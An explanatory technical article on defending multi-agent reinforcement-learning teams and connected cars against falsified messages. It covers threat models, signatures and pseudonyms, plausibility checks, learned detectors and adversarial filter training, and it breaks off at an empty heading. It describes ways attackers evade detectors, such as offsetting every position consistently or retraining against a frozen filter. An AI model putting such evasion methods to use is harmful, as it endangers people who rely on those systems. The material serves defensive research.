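# Defending communicating reinforcement-learning agents against corrupted messages

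## How learned agents communicate and how a message can be corrupted

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error, from a numerical reward, how to act together in a shared environment. Usually no agent sees the whole environment, so many teams exchange messages. In communicative multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent's decision rule takes both its own sensor readings and its teammates' messages as input. The messages improve the team's results, but by corrupting them an attacker can steer an agent whose own sensors work perfectly.

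Suppose five drones are searching a valley for a lost hiker, and each drone's camera covers only the ground below it. One drone, the receiver, has seen nothing yet. The other four, the senders, radio in coordinates for where the hiker probably is, and the receiver flies toward the place those reports indicate. If someone alters one of the four reports to give a spot eight kilometres away, the receiver may fly the wrong way even though its camera, motors and training are intact. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also uses drones on a wireless link as its motivating example.

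### The decision process

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it knows. The *return* is the total reward the team collects over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. If the drones lose a point for every minute the hiker stays missing, a detour lowers the return even if they still find the hiker. *Partial observation* means each agent observes only part of the true state, here the patch of ground it can see.

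The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, extended with messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, write it as a tuple. With a few letters changed, it is

$$\langle \mathcal{N}, S, A, P, R, \Omega, O, M, G, \gamma \rangle .$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the set of $N$ agents, $S$ is the set of states (the possible positions of all the drones and the hiker), and $A$ is the set of actions. When the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ and the team gets a shared reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$. Agent $i$ sees only an observation $O(s, i)$ from the set $\Omega$, not the state $s$. $M$ is the set of possible messages, and $G$ is the communication protocol, which turns all the agents' messages into the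 input $m_i^{in}$ that agent $i$ receives.

Each agent then has two policies, one for acting and one for sending:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}), \qquad \xi_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in}),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of its own observations and actions. Training searches for the policies with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At the moment of decision, a message attack leaves the receiver's $\tau_i$ alone and changes only $m_i^{in}$.

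Many popular methods use centralized training with decentralized execution. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that pooling all the agents' information steadies learning, because the environment keeps shifting from each agent's point of view while the others are also learning. Often a central *critic*, a network that estimates the expected return from all agents' information, guides their training in a simulator. The team discards the critic at deployment, and each drone then acts on its own history and whatever its teammates send.

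Messages in the simulator are normally uncorrupted, so the receiver learns to rely on them as much as is useful when nothing has tampered with them. This can leave it vulnerable to corrupted messages.

### Message protocols and how receivers combine messages

Designers can fix the message format by hand. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives the example of soccer robots programmed to report their position and proximity to the ball at each step. The format can also be learned. A network outputs a vector of numbers, and training adjusts the network until the vectors help the team. Many methods combine the two approaches. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues separate four choices (what to send, when and to whom, how to combine what arrives, and how to use it) and note that most recent methods learn at least one of them.

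A simple range check would catch a coordinate outside the valley. But an entry in a learned vector has no unit and no obvious range, so a receiver needs a model of what such vectors normally look like to detect a corrupted one.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' own system, CommNet, learns its messages and combines them by averaging. With $J$ agents, each holding an internal vector $h_j$ that summarizes what it knows, agent $j$ receives

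$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1} \sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$$

and computes its next internal vector from $h_j$ and $c_j$. The average works for any number of teammates in any order, which is much of its appeal. It is also very easy to push around. Say the four drones report the hiker at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 kilometres east of base, for an average of 2.0. Replace the last report with 10.0 and the average becomes 4.0. An attacker who wants the average at any chosen point $x$ need only send $4x - 6$. (CommNet averages learned vectors and passes the result through a network, so a real attack is less tidy, but the sum has the same weakness.) If valid entries must lie between $-L$ and $L$, one sender can still shift each entry of the average by up to $2L/(J-1)$.

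A missing message can also mislead the agent that expected it. The version of CommNet in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces a missing message with a vector of zeros before averaging. In the drone example, jamming the fourth report would lower the estimate from 2.0 to 1.5.

TarMAC, the system that Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, introduced, replaces the plain average with attention, a weighting that depends on content. Each message has two parts, a *signature* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$. The receiver $j$ computes a *query* $q_j$ from its own internal state and weights each value by how well the signature matches the query:

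$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_j \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i ,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the signature and the sums include the agent's own message. In one test on a grid of coloured shapes, an agent looking for blue began attending to a teammate just as that teammate passed something blue, and later reached the spot. Das and colleagues think the signature probably encoded the colour and the value the coordinates.

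Attention weights measure relevance, and the sender supplies half of what goes into them, so attention should not be treated as a defense. If a false signature scores 3 points higher than each of the other four in a team of five, the false value gets a weight of $e^3/(e^3+4)$, about 83%, whereas a plain average would give it 20%. A compromised drone whose signature resembles "I have found the hiker" could therefore do more harm with attention than under CommNet.

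### What an attacker may do

A *compromised sender* is one whose messages an attacker can change, regardless of how. Published threat models differ in at least four ways, and a defense that works under one may be useless under another.

An attacker may rewrite messages in transit over the radio link or take over the drone that sends them. Cryptography helps a good deal against the first attack, but Sun and colleagues note that even strong encryption of the link does not stop the second, because the message is false before it is sent. In Xue and colleagues' model, the hijacked agent keeps moving exactly as it was trained to and alters only its messages, so its movements do not reveal the attack. The receivers do not know which teammates the attacker controls. A participant that may behave in any way, including sending different falsehoods to different receivers, is called a *Byzantine agent*.

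**A few messages without limit, or all of them slightly.** Write $m_j$ for the honest message from sender $j$ and $\tilde m_j$ for what arrives. The two usual assumptions are

$$\#\{\, j : \tilde m_j \neq m_j \,\} \le C \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert \tilde m_j - m_j \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } j .$$

One assumption is that at most $C$ of the messages an agent receives at one step are false, where $C$ is called the *attacker bound*. Those messages can contain anything. Sun and colleagues require $C < (N-1)/2$, where $N$ is the number of agents, because voting cannot help once corrupted messages outnumber honest ones. With five drones, each drone receives four messages, and at most one can be false. Another assumption is that every message may be slightly wrong, but by no more than $\varepsilon$ on some measure of distance.

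Much of the older work on fooling neural networks uses the second assumption, and its defenses do not carry over to arbitrary changes to a message. Such a defense guarantees that the receiver's action stays the same if no message moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 50 metres, the guarantee covers four reports that are each 50 metres out, but not a single report that is eight kilometres out. Raising $\varepsilon$ to cover the whole valley does not fix this, because the only receiver that satisfies the guarantee is then one that ignores its teammates' messages. Conversely, a defense built for one arbitrary message has no guarantee against four small errors, because four is more than $C$.

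An attacker who can change only a few messages also has to choose which ones. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) found that choosing the messages with the most influence on the victim did at least as much damage as choosing at random in almost all the scenarios tested. A defense tested only against attacks on randomly chosen messages may therefore look better than it is.

A *fixed attacker* follows a rule set in advance, such as Sun and colleagues' random attacker, which fills a message with 1s and −1s. An *adaptive attacker* adjusts its messages to the defense in use, typically by learning what hurts the victim most. Xue and colleagues warn that a message filter can quickly become less effective once attackers know about it and adjust. Results against fixed attackers are therefore best read as an upper limit on the protection a defense gives.

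Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can realistically know. Xue and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's network, and call full knowledge too idealistic. Standen and colleagues assume full knowledge to study the worst case. Sun and colleagues want a defense that works equally well however much the attacker knows.

**One victim or the whole team.** The attacker may send the false coordinate to all the drones or to just one. Standen and colleagues call these broadcast and single-victim attacks. A single-victim attack can be easier to detect if the drones compare copies of the message, since the victim's copy differs from those its teammates received. Sun and colleagues report the reward of the one agent under attack, while Xue and colleagues' attacker tries to lower the team's return. These results are not directly comparable, because one drone can be sent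 to the wrong place without the team's return collapsing.

A smaller difference is that Xue and colleagues assume malicious agents stay covert by not coordinating with one another, while Sun and colleagues allow them to collaborate, which is harder to defend against.

### The test tasks

Four simulated tasks recur in this literature.

- *FoodCollector*: nine agents in a flat two-dimensional world each look for food of their own colour, avoid poison, and alert a teammate when they see that teammate's food.
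- *Predator Prey*: agents with a limited field of view hunt for prey, which stands still in some versions and moves in others.
- *Traffic Junction*: cars on crossing routes choose at each step whether to go or brake, and must not collide, though each sees only its immediate surroundings.
- *StarCraft combat*: each agent commands one unit in a small battle from the video game StarCraft II, usually in the benchmark SMAC or its more random successor, SMACv2.

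FoodCollector is the task closest to the drone search. Its message format is fixed by hand. Each message consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, two for the sender's location and six for its sensors' distance readings. Even an "arbitrary" false message therefore has to stay within those limits.

How much an attacker can gain depends on how much the team relies on messages, which varies even within one task. In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' Traffic Junction experiments, a run failed if any two cars collided. With their best type of controller, communication cut the failure rate from 9.4% to 1.6%. On a harder layout with four connected junctions, it helped much less, cutting the rate from 26.9% to 22.5% with a different controller. When the cars could see nothing around them, they still avoided collisions in about 90% of runs by relying on messages alone, so an attacker could presumably cause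 collisions most easily in that setting.

Sun and colleagues found that undefended agents facing a learned attacker sometimes earned less reward than agents that had never communicated. Any defense should therefore outperform a team that doesn't communicate, since a team can always stop communicating.

The other measure is *clean performance*, the team's return or accuracy when the defense is on and there is no attack. A receiver that discards every message can't be misled by false ones, but its clean performance is that of a drone searching alone. Most defenses fall somewhere between discarding every message and fully trusting them all.

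### Redundant and exclusive information

Where a defense falls between those extremes depends heavily on whether the messages overlap. If three of the four teammates have flown over the hiker, their coordinates should roughly agree, and one false report stands out against the other two. Sun and colleagues build their defense on the observation that honest messages are usually redundant in this way and point toward similar decisions. In one of their tasks, InventoryManager, the messages are almost entirely redundant. Ten distributors each see orders from some of the same 300 buyers, whose demand follows one shared pattern, so each distributor's report contains roughly the same information as the others.

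Suppose only one drone has flown over the ravine where the hiker fell. Its report is *exclusive information* because no other sender can confirm it. If the other three drones report empty ground in their own sectors, they do not contradict it. A receiver that waits for a second source will not go to the ravine, but one that trusts a single report will go wherever the sender directs it. It can be proved that messages alone cannot distinguish a lone honest sender from a lone dishonest one, so the receiver needs another source of information, such as its own camera.

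A defense that relies on subsets of the messages can fail even when no attacker is present. In the task Hallway, agents in separate corridors must reach a goal at the same moment while each sees only its own position, so each message carries information that no other message does. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a communication method fitted with Sun and colleagues' defense, which acts on small subsets of the messages and takes a vote. Without an attack, its success rate was 5.3% on one version of Hallway and 3.6% on another, while two methods that used all the messages scored between 98% and 100%. On one StarCraft map, the same voting method reached 77.8%, against 79.0% for the best of its rivals. Song and colleagues give the obvious explanation that every message in Hallway is essential, so a receiver that acts on a subset lacks a position it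 needs. The methods also differ in other ways, so voting may not account for the whole Hallway gap.

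## Checking who sent a message and whether it is plausible: vehicle networks

Cars face the same problem as the drones. A connected car broadcasts its position, speed and heading about ten times a second so that nearby cars can avoid it, and a false broadcast can make them brake for nothing. North American standards call this broadcast a Basic Safety Message, and European standards call it a Cooperative Awareness Message. Every field has a fixed meaning and a unit, unlike the entries of a learned vector, so the *ego vehicle*, which receives the data and must decide what to trust, can check a claimed position against physics. (Some cars also share processed camera and lidar data, which need other defenses.)

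### Signatures and certificates

A sending car has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The engineering association IEEE sets the American format for signed messages in its standard 1609.2-2022. The European standards body ETSI reuses much of that format, and its *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026) describes each part of a signed message.

The part that the car signs, $t$, consists of the content (here the position, speed and heading) and a header with the signing time and a code for the application. The car computes

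$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(H(t)),$$

where $sk$ is its private key and $H$ is a hash function, which turns $t$ into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters $t$ even slightly. The car sends $t$ and $\sigma$ along with its certificate, or a short code that identifies the certificate. The certificate contains the public key, a list of permissions, and the signature of the authority that issued it. The receiver then does the following:

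1. It checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, then the signature on the issuer's own certificate, and so on up to a root authority that it already trusts.
2. It confirms that the certificate is in date, is not on a revocation list, and permits this kind of message.
3. It recomputes $H(t)$ from what arrived and tests $\sigma$ against it with the public key.
4. It rejects the message if the signing time is too old, which stops an attacker from replaying yesterday's genuine messages.

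A valid signature proves that someone with the certificate's private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the content is true, which is the starting point of *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018). If a GPS unit is faulty or an owner has tampered with the car, the car signs false information and every receiver accepts the signature.

### Pseudonyms and revocation

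If a car signed every message with one certificate, anyone with a few roadside radios could follow it around a city. Cars therefore carry many short-lived *pseudonym certificates*, which do not reveal the car's identity, and switch between them. A consortium of carmakers developed the leading American design, described in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018), under an agreement with the US Department of Transportation. (V2X, for "vehicle to everything", covers messages between vehicles and to roadside equipment.) The design divides the work of producing certificates among several organizations to protect drivers from insiders as well as eavesdroppers. The European architecture in ETSI's *TS 102 940* (2021) divides it similarly. An enrolment authority gives the car a long-term credential, and a separate authorization authority issues the pseudonym certificates,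 which European standards call authorization tickets.

Changing pseudonyms more often gives a vehicle more privacy. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) describes one pseudonym per message as the ideal, but at ten messages a second, a vehicle would use 36,000 certificates in an hour of driving. Systems have to change pseudonyms much less often because rapid changes strain both the storage and the distribution of certificates, as *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes.

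Pseudonyms create a problem for any defense that counts senders. A car with several valid pseudonyms can use them all at once and pass for several cars, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Suppose a receiver hears from five apparent neighbors and its defense assumes that at most $C = 1$ of them is an attacker. One compromised car using three pseudonyms can send three of the five messages, and all three pass verification.

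Authorities can use two kinds of list to deal with a car they no longer trust. A *denylist* goes to the authorities that issue certificates, so the car gets no new ones. A *certificate revocation list* also goes to other vehicles, which then ignore anything signed with a listed certificate. With a denylist alone, the car can keep sending false messages until its stock of pseudonyms expires. In 2016, standards bodies proposed roughly this approach, revoking long-term credentials but not pseudonyms.

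Revocation lists act faster, but they need frequent updates that take up a lot of bandwidth, and a moving car may be out of contact when an update goes out. They can also reduce the driver's privacy somewhat, because several trusted parties may first have to work together to trace a pseudonym back to a vehicle. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes one privacy scheme, PUCA, that has no way to revoke credentials, and notes that no revocation protocol was then in use in real vehicles.

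### Plausibility checks

ETSI defines a misbehaving entity as a station that sends false or misleading messages using valid certificates. The definition deliberately covers broken equipment as well as attackers, since the receiver usually can't tell them apart. ETSI sorts checks for misbehavior by what the receiver compares the message with.

| ETSI class | The receiver compares the message with | Example of a failed check |
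|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed limits | A speed too high for that type of vehicle |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | A change of position that does not fit the claimed speed |
| 3 | Its map and other knowledge of the surroundings | A car at open-road speed where the map shows a building |
| 4 | Its own sensors | A position that disagrees with radar or lidar |
| 5 | Messages from other senders, or of other types from the same sender | Two cars claiming the same spot |

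Range checks appear in more than one class. If a radio reaches about 300 metres and a message gives its sender's position as 900 metres away, that position is probably false.

Consider a car that sends two messages 0.1 seconds apart. Both give its speed as 20 m/s, but the two positions are 12 metres apart. The receiver computes

$$\underbrace{\lVert p_2 - p_1 \rVert}_{12\ \text{m}} - \underbrace{v\,\Delta t}_{20 \times 0.1\ =\ 2\ \text{m}} = 10\ \text{m}$$

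and flags the pair if the gap exceeds some tolerance. To cover 12 metres in that time the car would have to be doing 432 km/h. Acceleration doesn't explain it, since even 10 m/s², about as hard as a road car can brake, changes the distance by only 5 centimetres. The tolerance is almost entirely an allowance for GPS error. If each position may be 3 metres off, the two errors can add up to 6 metres, and a gap of 10 metres still fails the check. If each may be 5 metres off, the same pair of messages just passes.

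This check shows that the messages conflict, but not which value is wrong. Either position or the speed could be false, or the GPS unit could have been catching up after a tunnel. An attacker can also avoid the check fairly easily by shifting every position 12 metres to the side from the start, because the error cancels out when one position is subtracted from the other. The ego vehicle's radar might reveal that there is no car at the claimed position.

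A more careful attacker can invent a car that brakes smoothly, with consistent position, speed and acceleration. Comparing the sender's messages with one another won't expose this. Radar helps only if the ego vehicle has a clear view of the place, and the radio is largely meant to warn about places it can't see. A report of a crash around a blind corner is often exclusive information, which no sensor on the ego vehicle can confirm. Other cars near the crash could confirm it, if they are real cars and not extra pseudonyms used by one car.

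*Learned detectors* replace or supplement these rules. A network reads a sequence of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings and learns from examples to tell false messages from honest ones. (Detectors inside trained teams of agents work on similar lines, but without the physics.)

### Reporting a suspicious sender

A car that detects a false message can report it to a *misbehavior authority*, which decides whether to revoke the sender's certificates. ETSI requires the report to include the suspicious messages and list the checks they failed. The reporting car signs the report under its current pseudonym and encrypts it so that only the authority can read it.

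In the worked example, the report must contain both messages, so the authority can redo the subtraction. The reporter can't have made the messages up, because the accused car signed both. A report that a position disagrees with the reporter's radar is weaker evidence. It may depend on sensor readings that only the reporter has, and a malicious reporter could invent those to get an honest car revoked.

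Reporting a suspicious message does not immediately protect the car that received it. The car sends its report whenever it next has a connection, perhaps at a charging station, and does not wait for a decision. ETSI's specification leaves open what the car should do about the message in the meantime. The 2018 European certificate policy requires monitoring for misbehavior but leaves the detailed reporting requirements to a later release.

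### The VeReMi datasets

Researchers mostly test detectors on VeReMi, a family of simulated message logs. VeReMi's *Datasets* page summarizes their history. The 2018 original simulated traffic in Luxembourg at three densities and included five attacks, all of which falsified positions. The VeReMi Extension of 2020 added realistic sensor errors and expanded the range to 19 attack types, including false speeds, delayed and replayed messages, and a Sybil attack that fakes a traffic jam. Attackers made up 30% of the vehicles in every simulation.

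VeReMi NextGen, from 2026, moved to a simulation of Ingolstadt in which 20% of vehicles attack. It has 15 attack types, six of them new, including feigned braking. Training and test data come from separate parts of the city, so a detector can't do well by memorizing the streets. VeReMi NextGen reports that its attacks are harder to detect than those in the Extension. It labels a message as an attack only if the message deviates from the truth by more than a set threshold, so a detector is not penalized for missing smaller falsehoods.

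These datasets are recordings, which limits what a good score means. The attackers in them do not adapt, and a recording cannot show whether a receiving car would have braked or swerved. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) finds a similar gap in some tools that run attacks live in simulation, because they measure detection but not how the vehicles move.

### How well recent detectors work

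Three numbers describe a detector. *Recall*, $R$, is the share of false messages that it flags. The *false-alarm rate*, $F$, is the share of honest messages that it flags. *Precision*, $P$, is the share of flagged messages that really are false, and it depends on how common false messages are. If they make up a share $\rho$ of all messages, then

$$P = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}.$$

A detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 has a precision of 89% if 30% of messages are false, which is close to the share of attackers in the Extension. Its precision drops below 2% if one message in a thousand is false, which is surely nearer to the rate on an ordinary road. A car that hears 50 others receives about 500 messages a second, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.001 produces about one false alarm every two seconds.

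The false-alarm rate is therefore the number to look for, and papers often leave it out. *MistralBSM* (2024) used a fine-tuned language model to reach 98% accuracy on a selection of attacks from the Extension. Accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so that figure alone can't show how often the model would flag an honest car.

Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, tested the more realistic case of missing data. They trained a detector by reinforcement learning, penalizing missed attacks more than false alarms. With 20% of the values deleted at random, it outperformed a strong conventional classifier. On cars that kept broadcasting the same false position, it had an accuracy of 0.82 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.88.

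Together, those two figures imply that the detector correctly flagged about 66% of all samples, correctly passed about 16%, and got the other 18% wrong. Its false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all the errors were missed attacks, to about 53% of honest samples, if they were all false alarms.

*Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) reports a weaker result. Its detector had a recall of 0.626 on VeReMi data, but its recall minus its false-alarm rate was only 0.050, so it must also have flagged about 58% of the honest messages. Attacks made up 45% of the data, so its precision was about 47%, compared with 45% for flagging messages at random.

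The same paper simulates 50 cars on a road under attack, including attacks with false data. The simulation assumes a recall of 0.999 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, which the detector achieved on messages sent over a single car's internal wiring. The simulated benefits are therefore not evidence that the detector can detect false messages sent between cars.

### Attack types absent from training

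A detector trained on known attacks may learn features specific to them, such as a position that never changes, and miss other kinds of false message. The proper test is to leave whole attack types out of training and see whether the detector still finds them. Few researchers seem to do this. *FAST-IDS* (2025) reviews earlier detectors and identifies several that were presented as able to catch new attacks but not shown to do so.

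*FAST-IDS* itself comes closer. Its first stage trains only on honest messages, so all 19 attack types in the Extension are new to it. This stage compresses each record of position, speed, acceleration and heading, reconstructs it, and measures the error, which should be unusual for false data. The best version flagged 85.9% of the attack data and recognized 99.7% of the honest data as normal.

*FAST-IDS* uses a narrow band of reconstruction errors to decide what is anomalous and a wider one to decide what is normal. An honest message can therefore fall into both groups, so the second figure does not imply a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The recall also looks fragile. Adding one layer to one of the networks cut it from 85.9% to 58.1%, and a version trained separately on files covering the whole day caught only 50.5% of attacks. The versions were compared on how well they caught these same attacks,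 and the best was chosen, so 85.9% is probably somewhat inflated.

However, the quantum-inspired detector did little better than chance on attack types left out of its training, although that test appears to have used data from inside vehicles. Sedar and Kalalas tried an attacker who fills gaps in the data with values chosen to resemble honest driving. This attacker often got past the detector, even though it needs only the averages and typical spread of honest data and no access to the detector. When the attacker instead suppressed otherwise complete data, the detector's performance fell more gradually than the conventional classifier's.

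The hand-written checks don't have this weakness, since a jump of 12 metres in a tenth of a second is physically impossible whatever the attack. But they miss lies that are consistent. So far there is no good evidence that learned detectors reliably catch those lies at a false-alarm rate low enough for use on real roads.

### Privacy against tracking a liar

*IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) addresses an attacker who builds up a good reputation by reporting potholes truthfully, then lies about an accident near a school. Under its scheme, cars gain trust slowly by reporting trivial events truthfully and lose it quickly by lying about serious ones. Cars that witness an event rate other cars' reports about it, and a central authority combines the ratings, giving less weight to witnesses who regularly disagree with the rest.

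In simulations with up to 25% attackers, IPEK wrongly accused 0.9% to 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack, while an older reputation system wrongly accused 7.8% to 49.7%. But IPEK took longer to detect attackers. When attackers also colluded to vouch for one another and discredit honest vehicles, IPEK failed once attackers made up about a third of all vehicles, as did the schemes Abasıkeleş-Turgut compared it with.

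IPEK assumes that each vehicle has one identity and always uses it, which pseudonyms are meant to prevent. If receivers know senders only by pseudonym, an attacker can send false messages, switch certificates and start again with a clean record. Even the simple speed check becomes weaker, because there is no earlier message to compare with the first one sent under a new pseudonym.

A receiver could try to link the two names itself. If one name disappears and another appears 2 metres further on at the same speed, both almost certainly belong to the same car. But anyone who can do this reliably can also track the driver home, so improving this defense weakens privacy.

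The standards leave the tracking of senders to the authorities. ETSI requires reports to be designed so that the misbehavior authority can't connect a car's pseudonym with its long-term identity, though other parts of the system may be asked to link pseudonyms during an investigation. This can identify a car that repeatedly sends false messages, but only afterward, and the receiving car never has the sender's history when it must decide whether to brake.

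A team of drones with a single owner has much less need for this compromise. Each drone can keep one key for its whole life, and its teammates can keep a record of how reliable it has been.

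## Detecting corrupted messages and reconstructing them

A drone's key identifies the sender of a message, and its record shows how reliable that drone has been, but an attacker who takes over a reliable drone gets both. The receiver then has to judge the message itself. Physical checks like those for cars rarely work on learned vectors, but another network can learn to recognize false vectors and estimate what an uncompromised drone would have sent.

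### A two-stage filter

Xue and colleagues built a filter of this kind, which processes messages before the receivers use them. At each step:

1. An *anomaly detector* $h$ takes each message separately and outputs the probability that it needs repair.
2. The filter draws a yes or no for each message at random, using that probability.
3. Each flagged message goes to a *reconstructor* $g$, which outputs a replacement vector.
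4. The team's usual protocol combines the replacements with the untouched messages, for instance by averaging in CommNet or by attention in TarMAC.

The detector and the reconstructor are small three-layer networks. Each takes a single message as input and uses no information from the receiver's sensors, other senders or earlier steps.

Suppose four drones report the hiker at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 10.0 kilometres east. The 10.0 is suspicious because it disagrees with the other three. But the filter can't compare reports, so it can flag the 10.0 only if false reports in its training data looked similar. If the attacker in training always added 8 to the honest coordinate, the reconstructor can learn to subtract 8 and recover 2.0.

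As before, $m_j$ is the honest message and $\tilde m_j$ the one that arrives. A label $y_j$ records whether the two differ. In simplified notation, training maximizes

$$J = J_{\text{return}} + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \log h(y_j \mid \tilde m_j)\Big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \lVert m_j - g(\tilde m_j)\rVert^2\Big],$$

with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ both set to 0.001.

- **Team return.** $J_{\text{return}}$ rewards the detector for flags that raise the team's return under attack. Each flag counts as an action, and the detector learns by reinforcement learning. This needs no labels.
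- **Correct verdicts.** The $\beta_1$ term rewards the detector for putting high probability on the right verdict, so it needs the ground-truth label $y_j$ for every message. Xue and colleagues added it because exploring such a large space of messages on reward alone tends to get stuck.
- **Accurate repairs.** The $\beta_2$ term penalizes the distance between the repaired message and the honest one. It doesn't use $y_j$, but it does need the honest original.

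Because a simulator generates the attacks, it can label the corrupted messages and supply the originals. A deployed team has neither, so it can't use the two loss terms that depend on them to learn from a new attack. The reconstructor also trains on honest messages, which it should return unchanged, because altering an honest message can do damage.

### Results against a fixed attacker

The experiments covered three communication methods that were prominent in 2022. For each one, Xue and colleagues trained a team without attacks, picked one agent at random, and trained a network to minimize the team's return by altering that agent's messages, with a small penalty for straying far from the honest message. They then froze the attacker and trained the filter against it.

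Three predators that communicated through CommNet hunted six prey, and at least two predators had to attempt a catch at the same moment for it to succeed. The attacker's early, random changes to the messages barely affected the return. Once trained, the attacker cut the return by 40% on one version of the task and by 33% on a version that penalized failed catches. The filter restored the return to nearly its level before the attack.

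TarMAC controlled the cars in Traffic Junction. On the easy layout, its success rate was 99.9% without an attack, 87.2% under attack and 96.4% with the filter, so the filter recovered almost three-quarters of the loss. On the hard layout, the rates were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, but the last two have error margins of 7 to 8 points, which are too wide to show that the filter helped.

Xue and colleagues also tested NDQ, which trains agents to send as little as possible, on two StarCraft maps. The attack cut its win rate sharply, and the filter brought it back to about 60% on one map and 55% on the other. When two agents in a team of four were compromised, the filter still restored cooperation but took much longer to train.

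Xue and colleagues tested whether both stages mattered by replacing them one at a time. Choosing at random which agent's message to repair, instead of using the detector, gave poor results. So did keeping the detector but replacing the reconstructor with a generator of random messages. The detector clearly matters, but the evidence for the reconstructor is weaker because a random message can itself mislead the receiver. A more natural comparison would be a filter that drops the messages it flags. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that repairing a message is better than deleting it.

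### Retraining the attacker

In all of those results, the attacker stopped learning before the filter started. Xue and colleagues also froze the finished filter on CommNet and trained the attacker again. The return fell by about 30% without the penalty and about 20% with it, and NDQ's filter failed in a similar way. The CommNet filter still gave some protection, since the original attack on an unfiltered team had reduced the return by 40% and 33%, respectively.

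The drone example suggests why this happens. A reconstructor that has learned to subtract 8 works only while the attacker adds 8. If the attacker switches to subtracting 8, a true value of 2.0 arrives as −6.0, and the reconstructor changes it to −14.0. More generally, the filter learns to recognize and undo one attacker's false messages. Once frozen, it is a fixed part of the environment, so a new attacker can learn its weaknesses by trial and error, even without access to its internals.

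### R-MACRL

Xue and colleagues' remedy, R-MACRL, treats attack and defense as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The aim is the filter strategy with the best worst case,

$$\max_{\text{filter}}\ \min_{\text{attacker}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ with the filter running. R-MACRL approximates it with an existing method called *policy-space response oracles*, which builds up a collection of strategies for each side:

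1. Play every filter in the collection against every attacker and record the average return in a table.
2. Find the best random mix of filters and the best random mix of attackers for that table.
3. Train a new attacker against the mix of filters, and a new filter against the mix of attackers.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat, until training produces nothing new or the allotted rounds run out.

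Mixing helps because an attacker can't exploit one filter's weakness if it may be facing another. Take these invented returns:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 28 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 38 |

Filter 1 alone guarantees a return of only 28, and filter 2 alone guarantees 30. If the team uses filter 1 with probability 0.4 and filter 2 otherwise, its expected return is $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 30 = 34$ against attacker 1 and $0.4 \times 28 + 0.6 \times 38 = 34$ against attacker 2. The guaranteed expected return therefore rises from 30 to 34, as long as these are the only two possible attackers.

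The measured gains were modest. The table gives the expected team return for a single filter and for R-MACRL. TarMAC's returns are negative because its cars can only lose points.

| Method and task | Single filter | R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| CommNet, penalty for failed catches | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| TarMAC, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 |
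| NDQ, first StarCraft map | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| NDQ, second StarCraft map | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The improvements of about 2% to 11% are consistent across all six tasks and larger than the error margins. The results with two attackers are less clear. On CommNet without the penalty, for example, the returns were 41.64 and 41.25, with error margins of more than a point.

If the loop converges, no new attacker that this training procedure can find will beat the final mix, but the procedure may stop early. Xue and colleagues retrained an attacker against the single filter but don't report doing so against the final mix, so how far R-MACRL fixes that weakness is uncertain. Sun and colleagues suggest removing detected messages before their vote, but for similar reasons they don't rely on the detection being accurate.

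### Herald

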